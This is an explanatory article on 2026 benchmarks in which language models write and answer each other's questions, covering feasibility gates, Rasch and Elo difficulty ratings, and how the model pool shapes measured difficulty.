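# Benchmarks written by the models they test: feasibility gates, selection and the meaning of measured difficulty

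## What is a benchmark written by the models it tests?

In a conventional benchmark for language models, someone assembles a set of questions with correct answers, puts the questions to each model and counts the correct replies. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement as a dataset, an answer key and a grading step, and note that nearly every claim that language models have improved relies on it. In 2026 several research groups published benchmarks in which the models being tested write the questions. Each model also answers the other models' questions, and in some versions it disputes the answers it gets back, so no human has to think up a hard question or know its answer in advance.

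### Why ordinary benchmarks wear out

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they score differently on it. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the remaining differences in their scores come mostly from noise and mistakes in the answer key, and researchers call the benchmark saturated.

Models have saturated a series of mathematics benchmarks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, about three years after its 2021 release. OpenAI's o1 solved almost all of MATH, a set of competition problems also from 2021, in December 2024. Evaluators also turned to the AIME, an American contest with new problems every year, and xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems as soon as they came out. Marro and colleagues, who trace this history, point out that each new benchmark took more expertise to write than the one before and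 saturated faster.

The current case is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built with mathematicians, with funding from OpenAI. A model may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a small program that returns its answer. It scores one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. In July 2025 Epoch added fifty research-level problems as a new top level, Tier 4. Professors and postdocs wrote most of them, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Each author spent some weeks on a piece of research and then condensed the result into one question that a computer could mark. The best model at launch scored about 5%, and Epoch warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of the set for decades.

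Models took fourteen months to solve all of the tier's problems between them. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31.3% by December 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The 5% and the 97.6% come from slightly different versions of the exam, though. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a corrected version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven, which left 43. These changes account for part of the climb, but they cannot account for a large part. Even if all nineteen faulty problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored about 60% on the original fifty, far above what the models of July 2025 scored.

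The repairs also show that hard questions take a lot of work to check, as well as to write. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the grading program for one problem was found to be wrong, and Epoch had to re-mark old solutions. In another case, the published wording of a sample problem was wrong, and several models had correctly answered the misprinted version. 量子位 reports that for the large audit later that year, Epoch had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems in the human-written benchmark before mathematicians reviewed them.

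In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) mention a $500,000 prize pool for the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in many academic fields. The host of Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says that most benchmarks now saturate within months and very good ones within a year or two, while building them costs millions of dollars. His guest Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, thinks this view is too pessimistic. He argues that budgets can grow with AI companies' revenue, and that even a benchmark that saturates on the day of release shows something definite about what models can do.

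Burnham has a point, since people can still write questions that every model fails. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, asked five models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Marro and colleagues' claim that humans can no longer reliably supply hard questions with verified answers depends heavily on the word "reliably". But a benchmark can't rank models that all score zero, any more than it can rank models that all get full marks. Questions with verified answers that only some of the strongest models get right are scarce.

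### Letting the candidates examine each other

Mathematicians of the Italian Renaissance used duels to compare two people when nobody else was qualified to examine them. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged the Venetian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia to one. Each man was to deposit thirty problems with a notary, and whoever solved more of the other's problems within fifty days would win. Tartaglia quickly solved all thirty of Fior's problems, while Fior solved none of his. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) model their system on this duel. Henniger and Poesia do the same, and add that Tartaglia's win revealed that he had a general method for cubic equations when no such method was public.

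Henniger and Poesia list what made these duels a good test. The public could confirm that a solution worked without following the reasoning behind it. A problem could be as hard as its author liked, as long as it was well defined and he could solve it himself, so the test had no fixed maximum difficulty. Famous hard problems gave no advantage, because a well-read opponent would know the solutions.

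The thirty-to-nil result shows that Tartaglia's problems were too hard for Fior, but not how hard they were in general. They might have been too hard for every mathematician in Italy, or only for those who lacked one particular method.

The modern systems replace the two men with a pool of language models. The model that writes a question and supplies its answer is the author (also called the benchmarker, questioner or proposer in the papers), and a model that answers another's question is a solver. The easiest way to stump an opponent is to ask something that has no answer, so a question counts only if it passes a feasibility gate, a test that it is well posed and, in the stricter systems, that the author's answer is correct.

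In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a system by Marro and colleagues, eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. Each model then tried to answer the other seven models' questions. There is no trusted answer key. Instead, models act as critics, and an answer counts as correct if none of them can identify a specific, checkable fault in it, such as a counterexample. Other models in the pool vote on whether an alleged fault is real. If they disagree, a person with a master's or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decides only whether the fault is real. These decisions took people about 90 hours over the whole experiment.

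The Token Games is closer to the original duel. Two models take turns posing puzzles to each other over fourteen rounds. A puzzle is a short Python function that returns true or false, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return true. (A trivial example is a function that returns true only for a positive number whose square is 1,369. The solution is 37.) Running the code decides who was right, so the system needs no human or model judge. Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels among 18 models for about $2,400. They compare that sum with the prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam, which is slightly unfair because the prize money paid for a lasting set of questions, while the duels produced a ranking.

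MathDuels has the largest pool. Xu and colleagues had 19 models write 30 problems each and attempt all the problems written by the others. A program checks whether each solver's final answer is mathematically equal to the author's. If any solver's answer fails this check, GPT-5.4 acts as verifier and judges whether the problem is sound and which answer is right. If the problem is sound but its author got the answer wrong, the problem still counts, and the verifier's chosen answer replaces the author's. The verifier rejected 11 of the 570 problems, and no human took part in the marking. GPT-5.4 was also a contestant and was the strongest solver.

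*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a more loosely related system. Eight models take turns writing a question with a reference answer, the others answer it, and every model scores the others' answers.

### Turning wins and losses into ratings

These systems produce a long record of which models solved which questions. Simple percentages summarize it poorly because each model answers a different set of questions. No model answers its own questions, so the model that wrote the hardest ones is the only model that doesn't have to answer them, and its percentage will overstate its ability.

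The usual remedy is the Rasch model, a formula from the theory of educational testing. It gives every solver a strength *s* and every question a difficulty *d*, and it makes the chance of success depend only on the gap between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s* − *d*)))

A computer searches for the strengths and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most probable, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard beforehand. A question that only strong solvers get right ends up with a high *d*, and a solver that gets such questions right ends up with a high *s*.

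Both numbers are in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. If a solver's strength equals the question's difficulty, the odds are even. Each additional logit of strength multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72.

| Strength minus difficulty | Odds of success | Chance of success | Same gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 logit | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 174 |
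| 2 logits | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 347 |

The formula works in the other direction too: a solver one logit weaker than the question is difficult succeeds 27% of the time.

Statisticians who rank players or teams call the same formula the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. In it, *s* and *d* are the strengths of two opponents and P is the chance that the first beats the second. Xu and colleagues point out that the two models are mathematically identical if each attempt is treated as a match between a solver and a question. They fit their data this way, as do Marro and colleagues, who also split each question's difficulty into a part due to its author and a part specific to the question. Henniger and Poesia use Bradley-Terry in its original sense, with two models as opponents and a whole duel as the match. Their fit rates each model but does not estimate the difficulty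 of individual puzzles.

The last column of the table gives Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Elo uses powers of 10 where the Rasch model uses powers of *e*, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance for the stronger side. One logit is therefore 400/ln 10 points, or about 174. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger side a 64% chance. In The Token Games, GPT-5.4 ranks first with a rating of 1746, and GPT-5.5 is second with 1445. With a lead of 301 points, or 1.73 logits, GPT-5.4 should score about 85% against GPT-5.5, counting a draw as half a win. This estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's rating alone runs from 1628 to 1959.

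Elo points mean different things in different systems. In MathDuels, a model rated 174 points above a question has a 73% chance of solving it, while in The Token Games the same lead over an opponent applies to the result of a fourteen-round match.

Unlike a question's length, its measured difficulty *d* may depend on how the questions in the fit were selected. Models chose which questions to ask, presumably to beat the other models, and only the questions that passed the gate entered the fit.

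The formula also gives each question a single difficulty, the same for every solver. Suppose four solvers of equal strength attempt two questions. Each solver has an even chance on the first question, while on the second, two always succeed and the other two always fail because they share some gap in what they can do. On average, half the solvers fail each question, so the fit gives both questions the same *d*. A high rating therefore doesn't show whether a question is hard for capable solvers in general or only for the particular models in the pool.

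## How does a question pass a feasibility gate?

The rule for admitting questions matters as much as the formula that rates them. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking and The Token Games check a question before the solvers attempt it, while MathDuels checks a question only after some solver has answered it incorrectly.

### Attacking the question first

Marro and colleagues took their 44 topics from the main headings of the Mathematics Subject Classification, a standard catalogue of mathematical fields. They gave each author model one slot per topic, for a total of 352 slots. For each slot, the model must write one problem with a complete solution. Marro and colleagues warn it in the prompt that they will verify the solution first and reject the question if the solution fails.

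The author drafts a question and answer, then checks its own draft and marks it pass or fail. If the draft fails, the author revises it, for up to five rounds. If no draft passes, the attempt fails. Solvers later check their answers the same way, and critics check their criticisms. These self-checks are meant to remove trivial mistakes before another model has to deal with them.

Next, each of the seven other models may attack the question or the author's answer. One successful attack eliminates the question. The author can then see its earlier attempts and try again, up to a total of five attempts per slot, so it could write as many as 25 drafts on one topic. Marro and colleagues allowed the retries so that weaker models would get at least some questions into the pool. The authors filled 271 of the 352 slots, and four of the eight models filled all of theirs.

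Seven solvers attempt each admitted question, which gives 1,897 usable pairs of question and solver. If a solver can't produce an answer that passes its own check, the author wins the pair, which happened 78 times. Otherwise, the author must either accept the solver's answer or attack it, and no other model can object. A solver's answer therefore has to withstand only one critic, possibly a weak model, rather than the seven that an author's answer faces.

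### What counts as a fault

A critic that claims an answer is wrong must supply a witness, which Marro and colleagues define as something that certifies an error and that a reader can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. Suppose a fifty-page proof relies on the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. The number 40 is a witness against it, because 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41. A reader can check this in a minute without understanding the other forty-nine pages.

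Marro and colleagues write the check as a function:

Check(*w*; *q*, *a*, *B*) = upheld, rejected or unresolved

Here *w* is the witness, *q* the question, *a* the answer and *B* the verifier's budget of time and effort. The verifier may be a model, a person or a panel. An answer is critique-resilient if no critic in the pool produces a witness against it that the verifier upholds within the budget. The same answer might fail with better critics, a better verifier or a larger budget.

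The approach has some theoretical support. Marro and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, who showed that for a broad class of problems, a judge with limited computing time can settle a dispute between two stronger debaters even if it couldn't solve the problem itself. But some subjects don't offer witnesses of this kind. For example, nobody can refute a judgment of literary merit with a counterexample. Mathematics is a favourable case, and the only one Marro and colleagues tested.

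A critic can make three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Typical witness | Result if upheld at the gate | Result if upheld after a solver has answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness: the answer contains a specific error | A counterexample, a faulty step in the algebra | The question is out | The author wins the pair |
| Obscurity: nobody can check the answer within the budget | A major step without justification, an undefined symbol | The question is out | The author wins the pair |
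| Ill-posedness: the question itself is defective | Two incompatible readings, contradictory conditions | The question is out | The question is out, along with every result on it |

Because of the obscurity claim, a sound question with a correct answer still fails the gate if its author skipped a step that critics needed. Without a rule like this, an author or solver could protect a doubtful answer by leaving out the parts that a critic might refute. The drawback is that the gate also tests how well an author explains its answer.

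Marro and colleagues also require that the verifier never uphold a bad witness. Under that condition, an upheld claim of incorrectness proves that the answer is wrong, but surviving criticism shows only that nobody identified an error. The system counted 1,226 of the solvers' answers as correct, and in 1,201 of those cases the author simply accepted the answer. The record doesn't show whether the author recognised a correct answer or overlooked a mistake.

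### Settling a dispute

When a model contests a claim against it, the two sides debate in writing for up to five turns each, and either can concede early. The six models not involved in the dispute then vote. If they all give the same verdict, that verdict stands. Otherwise a person reads the claim, the witness and the debate, and decides. If the person can't decide, the result is discarded.

The judges can give verdicts other than yes and no. If only some of a critic's objections are right, the claim succeeds. But if an answer is wrong and the critic has misidentified the error, the claim fails and the answer counts as correct, even though the judges have agreed that it is wrong. The same applies to questions. If a critic says that an integral in a question diverges, when the real defect is that the question never specifies a domain, the judges must reject the claim. The defective question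 then stays in the benchmark unless another critic finds the real problem.

This follows from the method's basic idea. The judges are supposed to decide only whether a particular objection is right, because the method is meant for problems they may be unable to solve. A judge allowed to fail an answer for any reason would be grading the whole answer.

The judges settled most disputes without human review. Solvers answered in 1,819 of the 1,897 pairs, and authors attacked 618 of those answers. The judges unanimously upheld 566 of the attacks and unanimously rejected 10. That leaves 42 for people to decide, although Marro and colleagues report 44. People also ruled on 16 attacks on authors' own answers and one claim that a question was ill-posed.

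Besides these 61 claims, people decided another 125 from preliminary experiments and earlier attempts at questions, for a total of 186. If the roughly 90 hours of human labour cover all of these, each claim took about half an hour on average. The adjudicators could use any tool they liked, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. A second person reviewed decisions made with low confidence, and a third settled any disagreement.

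Under the strict unanimity rule, two judges who both think a claim should fail count as disagreeing if their reasons differ. Even so, the judges needed human help less often than one might expect.

### One question and its dispute

Marro and colleagues publish one dispute in detail. The question is about a compact self-adjoint operator, roughly an infinite matrix described by a list of numbers called eigenvalues. The question's three parts are to prove that the eigenvalues tend to zero, to say when the sum of their squares is finite, and to explain why this matters.

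The challenged answer gets the first two parts right. In the third, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues and calls the result the trace norm, a standard measure of an operator's size. That quantity is actually the Hilbert-Schmidt norm. The trace norm is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values.

The critic claims that the answer is incorrect and gives as its witness the line that pairs this formula with the wrong name. By trying the eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a judge can see that the mistake is more than a slip of terminology. Their squares sum to about 1.64, but the eigenvalues themselves sum to infinity. The critic also objects to a general statement in the answer that holds only in certain settings. In the debate, the model defending the answer concedes both points.

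Five of the six judges uphold the critic's claim, each with the highest possible confidence. The sixth, GPT-3.5, votes to reject it, although its written reasoning is that the defender has shown the criticism to be valid by conceding the errors. The vote contradicts both this reasoning and the judges' instructions, which treat a concession as confirming the claim. Even so, one dissenting vote is enough to send the dispute to a person.

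The published example ends before the person's verdict, but the rules determine what would follow from each one. If the person upholds the claim against a solver's answer, the author wins the pair, and the result enters the fit as a failed attempt on this question. If the person upholds it against the author's own answer, the question is dropped and the author has to write another, provided it has attempts left. If the person rejects the claim, the answer survives this challenge with the wrong norm still in it.

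### Running the author's answer

Henniger and Poesia avoid such disputes by allowing only questions that a computer can mark. In The Token Games, a model writes a puzzle as a function and submits its own solution, an input that should make the function return true. The system runs the function on that input in an isolated environment. If the function returns false, crashes or takes too long, the puzzle is invalid and the opponent gets a point without doing anything.

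If the puzzle passes, the solver sees the function but not the author's input or private notes. It can submit any input that works. A correct solution makes the round a draw, and a failure gives the author a point. The system scores the solver's attempt as mechanically as the author's answer. In one round, Claude Opus 4.8 lost because it put formatting marks around its answer, even though it had found exactly the string that the author had in mind.

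The 918 duels produced 12,852 puzzles. The gate rejected 3,621 of them, or 28.2%. Solvers solved 7,141 of the others and failed on 2,090.

The gate tests only the input that a puzzle's author supplies, so it can reject solvable puzzles along with impossible ones. DeepSeek V3.2 once wrote a puzzle that required a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117. It supplied 123,456, which is wrong, and lost the round, although 394,033 is a solution. In another round, Grok 4.20 wrote a puzzle that required a value equal to zero whose reciprocal is negative. It supplied negative zero, which would satisfy the usual standard for computer arithmetic. But Python raises an error on division by zero, and Henniger and Poesia note that no input can satisfy the puzzle.

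Passing the gate proves that a puzzle has a solution. This is a stronger guarantee than surviving criticism, since it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding mistakes. But it doesn't show that a solver could find the solution. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote a six-line puzzle that amounts to finding a factor of a very large number, and its opponent, Grok 4.20, failed to solve it. The intended factor was 2¹²⁷ − 1, a prime with 39 digits. A computer can instantly confirm that one number divides another, but finding an unknown factor of that size can take far longer.

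Henniger and Poesia tested how often this happens by giving each author its own valid puzzles again, without its notes. Either the author on this second attempt or its opponent in the duel solved 95.0% of the valid puzzles. The remaining 5% came mostly from the strongest authors. Henniger and Poesia take these puzzles as a sign of genuine difficulty rather than unsolvability, but the code had already ruled out unsolvability. Two failed attempts at each puzzle don't establish whether anyone could solve it by reasoning from the function alone.

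Passing the gate also doesn't show that a puzzle tests what it was written to test. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote another puzzle that was supposed to require a theorem about remainders, with 233,341,700,023 as the answer. GPT-5.5 answered 1, which also worked. The round was a draw, just as it would have been if GPT-5.5 had used the theorem.

### Checking after the solvers have tried

In MathDuels, by contrast, a problem goes to the solvers before any independent check. Xu and colleagues have each model write five problems in each of six broad areas of mathematics. The model first writes its own prompt for the task, then a problem and answer, then one or more harder versions. The answer must be a single mathematical expression.

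If all the solvers agree with the author, nobody checks the problem further. If at least one disagrees, the verifier, GPT-5.4, receives the problem, the author's answer, and the solvers' different answers with their reasoning. The verifier keeps the problem only if it has a single well-defined answer, and the system then marks every solver against the answer the verifier picks.

For example, Kimi K2.5 wrote a question about how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. On a clock face, this means choosing hours so that any two are at least three hours apart. Kimi's answer was 199, and the system replaced it with the correct answer, 98. There is one way to choose no hours, 12 ways to choose one, 42 to choose two, 40 to choose three and 3 to choose four. Sixteen models answered the question correctly.

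In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, Kimi's problem would be rejected as soon as a critic proved that 199 was wrong, and in The Token Games its author would lose a point for the wrong answer. In MathDuels the problem remains valid, although Xu and colleagues limit the credit its author can earn. Keeping such problems is a sensible way to avoid wasting questions, but it makes the correct answer depend on one contestant's judgment, with no debate, panel or appeal to a human.

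The problems that every solver gets right make up 39% of the valid problems. Except where the verifier had already replaced the author's answer, the only evidence that these problems are sound is that the author and all the solvers reached the same result. That is fairly good evidence for a short calculation, but it wouldn't expose an ambiguity that all the models resolved in the same way.

League of LLMs has no feasibility gate, and the models score one another's work against whatever reference answer the question's author supplied. Guo and colleagues did have at least three people check every question and reference answer. The annotators identified no unsolvable or inconsistent questions among the 40 in mathematics and 40 in programming. This is surprising, because the gates in the two systems that reject authors' wrong answers turned away large numbers of questions. The human check was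 done for the experiment and isn't part of the system, so another run wouldn't include it. Guo and colleagues also describe an automatic filter for long-term use, but it removes questions that are too similar to earlier ones, whether or not they are sound.

The three systems with checks differ most in how they handle imperfect questions:

| Type of question | Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | The Token Games | MathDuels |
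|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, but the author's answer is wrong | Out, if a critic proves the error | Out, and the opponent scores | Stays, with a new answer if the verifier sees the error |
| No correct answer exists | Out, if a critic demonstrates the defect | Out, and the opponent scores | Out, if a solver disagrees with the author and the verifier sees the defect |
| Sound and correctly answered, but badly explained | Out, if a critic identifies the gap | Stays | Stays |
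| Sound, but only the author can solve it | Stays, if the author's answer survives | Stays | Stays, if the verifier confirms the author's answer |

These differences make the rejection rates hard to compare. MathDuels excluded 11 of 570 problems, or 2%, while 23% of the slots in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking stayed empty and The Token Games rejected 28% of its puzzles. The 2% doesn't count sound problems whose authors got the answer wrong. The 23% counts slots left empty after up to five attempts, so the share of individual questions that failed must have been higher. The 28% counts every puzzle whose author's answer failed, including ones like DeepSeek's that had a solution.

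## How is difficulty estimated, and relative to whom?

Once a question passes the feasibility gate, the only evidence of its difficulty is how solvers do on it. Each solver tries it once, so a question gets seven attempts in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking and eighteen in MathDuels. The two systems estimate difficulty from these few attempts in different ways.

### An author's usual level, plus a residual

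Marro and colleagues start from the Rasch formula but split the question's difficulty in two:

P(success) = σ(β − α − δ)

Here σ converts a difference in logits into a probability of success, as in the Rasch formula. Each solver has a strength β and each author a strength α. Each question has a residual δ, which is how much harder or easier it is than its author's usual questions. If an author's strength is 1.5 and a question's residual is −0.5, the question's difficulty is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and a solver of strength 1.0 has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

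The outcomes alone can't determine all these numbers. Adding 3 to every solver's strength and every author's strength leaves the differences between them unchanged, so every predicted chance stays the same. Marro and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring the solvers' strengths to sum to zero, so zero is the average strength in the solver pool. Raising one author's strength by 1 and lowering the residuals of all that author's questions by 1 also leaves every prediction unchanged, so only the priors determine how much to attribute to the author and how much to the residuals.

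A prior is an assumption about which values are plausible before any results come in. Marro and colleagues give every strength and residual a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centred on zero. The penalty on a value grows with its distance from zero, and grows faster when the prior is narrower. The priors' standard deviations are 5.755 logits for authors, 4.482 for solvers and 1 for residuals. The paper's main text says that all three come from empirical Bayes, which means choosing the standard deviations that make the observed outcomes most probable. But the appendix describes the one for residuals as "arbitrarily fixed to 1".

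The fit penalizes large author strengths lightly and large residuals heavily, so it attributes whatever difficulty an author's questions share to the author's strength. An author's fitted residuals add up to only about a thirty-third of its strength. Author strength is therefore very nearly the average difficulty of the author's admitted questions.

The priors also matter for single questions. Without them, a question that all seven solvers failed would have infinite difficulty. With them, its difficulty depends partly on who wrote it. Suppose seven solvers of strength 0 all fail a question, and hold the strengths of solvers and author fixed:

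| Author's strength | Fitted difficulty, residual width 1 | Fitted difficulty, residual width 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.95 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 2.72 |

With a residual width of 1, two questions with identical records are estimated to be almost a full logit apart in difficulty. This is a reasonable way to treat scarce data, because an author's other questions are some evidence about its next one. But a question's rating then partly reflects its author, and an exceptionally hard question from a weak author will tend to be rated easier than it is. The data did not determine the residual width, and doubling it would raise both difficulty estimates and narrow the gap between them.

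For each of the four models that filled all their slots, author strength is based on 308 outcomes. For GPT-3.5 it is based on only 56, because only eight of its questions passed the gate.

### Rating each question separately

In MathDuels, Xu and colleagues fit a difficulty for each problem, using a formula with no term for the problem's author. They then average the difficulties of each author's valid problems to get that author's rating.

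Xu and colleagues also need a penalty to keep the difficulties finite. They use λ*d*² for a problem of difficulty *d*, which pulls all problems towards the same difficulty, whoever wrote them. For the 39% of problems that every solver solved, only this penalty stops the fitted difficulty from falling without limit. If eighteen solvers of strength 2 all solve a problem, the fit puts its difficulty at about −3.5 with λ = 0.01 and about −1.9 with λ = 0.1, a difference of about 290 Elo points. Xu and colleagues call their penalty mild but don't give the value of λ. These easy problems count towards the averages, so the gaps between author ratings depend partly on that value.

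Xu and colleagues cap the credit that a model gets for writing problems it can't solve itself, so that it can't use them to inflate its author rating. If the problems that it wrote and answered correctly have an average rating of 1,200, a problem that it answered wrongly counts for at most 1,200 towards its author rating, even if the solvers' failures put that problem at 1,700. The fit still uses the full 1,700 when it estimates the solvers' strengths.

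### Hard questions or sharp criticism?

In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a solver's mistake counts only if the model that wrote the question proves it. Author strength therefore combines skill at writing questions that other models fail with skill at proving their mistakes.

The mixture can create large gaps between authors whose questions are equally hard. Suppose solvers of equal strength give wrong answers to 40% of two authors' questions, and neither author ever wins with a false accusation. An author that detects 90% of the wrong answers wins 36% of its pairs, while one that detects 50% wins 20%. This difference in criticism alone creates a gap of 0.81 in log odds, or about 141 Elo points.

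Marro and colleagues considered giving each model a separate strength as a critic, but abandoned this because the outcomes can't identify it. Suppose a solver's answer survives the author's criticism. If the question was easy, the fit should lower the author's strength as a question writer and raise the solver's strength. If the author missed a real error, the fit should lower only the author's strength as a critic. The recorded result is the same in both cases. Comparing several critics' verdicts on the same answer could partly separate the two skills, which Marro and colleagues leave to future work.

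How much this matters depends on how many errors the question-writing models miss. To check this, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4, which is stronger than any model in their pool, review the models' criticisms. It agreed with 88% to 96% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Even for GPT-3.5, agreement was 95%, although GPT-5.4 judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct.

These figures probably don't measure missed errors. Marro and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses. The scores are almost exactly what we would expect if nearly every verdict in the test were an allegation of error. In that case, the agreement rate shows how often an alleged error is real. In the example, the author that detects only half of the failures but never makes a false accusation would score 100%.

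Marro and colleagues warn against treating author strength as a general capability, since a model that writes harder questions isn't necessarily a better model. They give more weight to solver strength.

### Do strong solvers write hard questions?

All three systems show some relation between the two roles. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

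| System | Models | Correlation between solver and author rankings | What the author's score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | 8 | 0.69 | Failures on admitted questions, if the author proves them |
| The Token Games | 18 | 0.81 | Share of all rounds in which a valid puzzle defeated the opponent |
| MathDuels | 19 | 0.59 (calculated from the published ratings) | Average difficulty of valid problems, with the cap |

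The differences between these correlations shouldn't carry much weight. With only eight models, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and 0.69 falls short. Marro and colleagues nevertheless argue that the imperfect match supports keeping two strengths per model. They note that Llama 4 Maverick ranks notably higher as a solver than as an author, while GPT-4o does the opposite.

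The 0.81 correlation comes from Henniger and Poesia, who count an invalid puzzle as a failed round for its author. An author has to solve its own puzzles to do well, so their measure of question writing also depends a good deal on solving ability. Their published results give a correlation of about 0.72 if only valid puzzles are counted. The effect of counting invalid puzzles is clearest for GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort. Two thirds of its puzzles were invalid, and it ranks twelfth of 18 by rounds won as an author, but its valid puzzles stumped opponents 28% of the time, the fifth-highest rate.

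GPT-5.4 leads as both solver and author in The Token Games. In MathDuels it is the strongest solver, with a rating of 2268, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is the strongest author by 151 points. Solvers got 62.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems right on average, the lowest rate for any author. With the two roles weighted equally, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first overall in MathDuels with 1919 to GPT-5.4's 1870, although the confidence intervals overlap. Grok 4.20 is seventh as a solver and last as an author. Gemini 3 Flash at low effort is last as a solver and eighth as an author.

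Xu and colleagues compare problems by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 to show what separates strong problem authors from weak ones. Gemini's problem is to count the groups (a kind of algebraic structure) with 2,024 elements that satisfy a certain condition. A solver has to work out what the condition implies before calculating anything, and only eight models succeeded. Grok's problem is to find the size of a number system relative to the rational numbers. Standard formulas give two factors, 3 and 6, and the answer is their product, which every solver got right. Evidently, a model that can carry out a long calculation can't necessarily devise a problem that needs more than calculation.

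### What changes when the pool changes

Marro and colleagues call difficulty endogenous when it comes from observed outcomes rather than from labels assigned in advance. The pool of models affects this difficulty because its members write the questions and critics remove some of them. The choice of solvers can also determine where zero lies on the difficulty scale and, if the Rasch formula fits the data badly, can change the estimated differences between questions.

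MathDuels shows that the same models can write problems of very different difficulty under different instructions. Xu and colleagues had their four strongest author models write problems with and without the extra steps in the procedure. Solvers failed 5.1% of 432 attempts when the models wrote a problem in one step, 9.5% when the models first wrote their own prompts, and 25.0% when they also made the problems harder in later rounds.

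Even the apparent difficulty of a whole subject depends on which problems the models write. Solvers got 82.5% of attempts right in discrete mathematics and 92.2% in probability and statistics. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of problems that models tend to write in each field, and don't claim that one field is harder than the other. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem that needed a lot of machinery, and 17 models solved it. Only 11 solved its two-sentence problem about colouring the corners of a twelve-sided figure.

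Problems written by stronger models can also expose failures in models that looked nearly perfect before. Xu and colleagues treat Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as newcomers, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5, the three most accurate of the remaining models, as the previous leaders. They report that 27.6% of the newcomers' problems were missed by at least one previous leader, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by the other 17 models.

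The paper gives the number of newcomer problems as 275, which can't be right if each of the two newcomers wrote 30. The percentages fit 16 of 58 problems and 40 of 501, which add up to the 559 valid problems in the run. Even with only 58 newcomer problems, the difference is too large to be chance. But the 17 other authors include weak models and versions running at low effort. As an author, GPT-5.2 trails GPT-5.4 by only 46 points, so comparing the newcomers with the best of the older authors would probably show a much smaller gap. Xu and colleagues also compared the models within a single run of all 19, rather than before and after the newcomers joined. Their result supports the claim that adding strong authors adds hard problems, but it doesn't show how the ratings of the older problems would change.

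Critics affect difficulty by filtering which questions reach the solvers. After adding a stronger critic, some questions that passed before may fail the gate, and the average difficulty of the remaining questions may go up or down.

The zero point of the scale depends on which solvers are in the pool, because the centring rule sets their average strength to zero. Suppose a pool has three solvers with strengths −1, 0 and 1, and a question has difficulty 1. If a fourth solver with strength 2 joins, the average strength becomes 0.5, so the rule subtracts 0.5 from every strength and difficulty. The question's difficulty falls to 0.5, but the strongest of the original solvers still has an even chance of answering it correctly, because its own strength has also fallen from 1 to 0.5.

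MathDuels avoids this shift by fixing one solver, Grok 4.1 Fast, at 1500 points. The Token Games fixes Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1000 because its name comes first alphabetically. These choices keep the scale's zero in place as long as the reference model stays available and its behaviour doesn't change, which isn't guaranteed. By the time Marro and colleagues ran their follow-up experiments, Google had deprecated Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of their eight models.

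### When the choice of solvers matters

If the Rasch formula fitted perfectly, changing the solvers would change only the zero point of the difficulty scale for a fixed set of questions. A solver of strength *s* has log odds of *s* − *d*₁ of correctly answering a question of difficulty *d*₁, and *s* − *d*₂ for one of difficulty *d*₂. The difference is *d*₂ − *d*₁, which does not depend on *s*. Results from weak and strong solvers would therefore give the same estimate, apart from noise, of how much harder one question is than the other.

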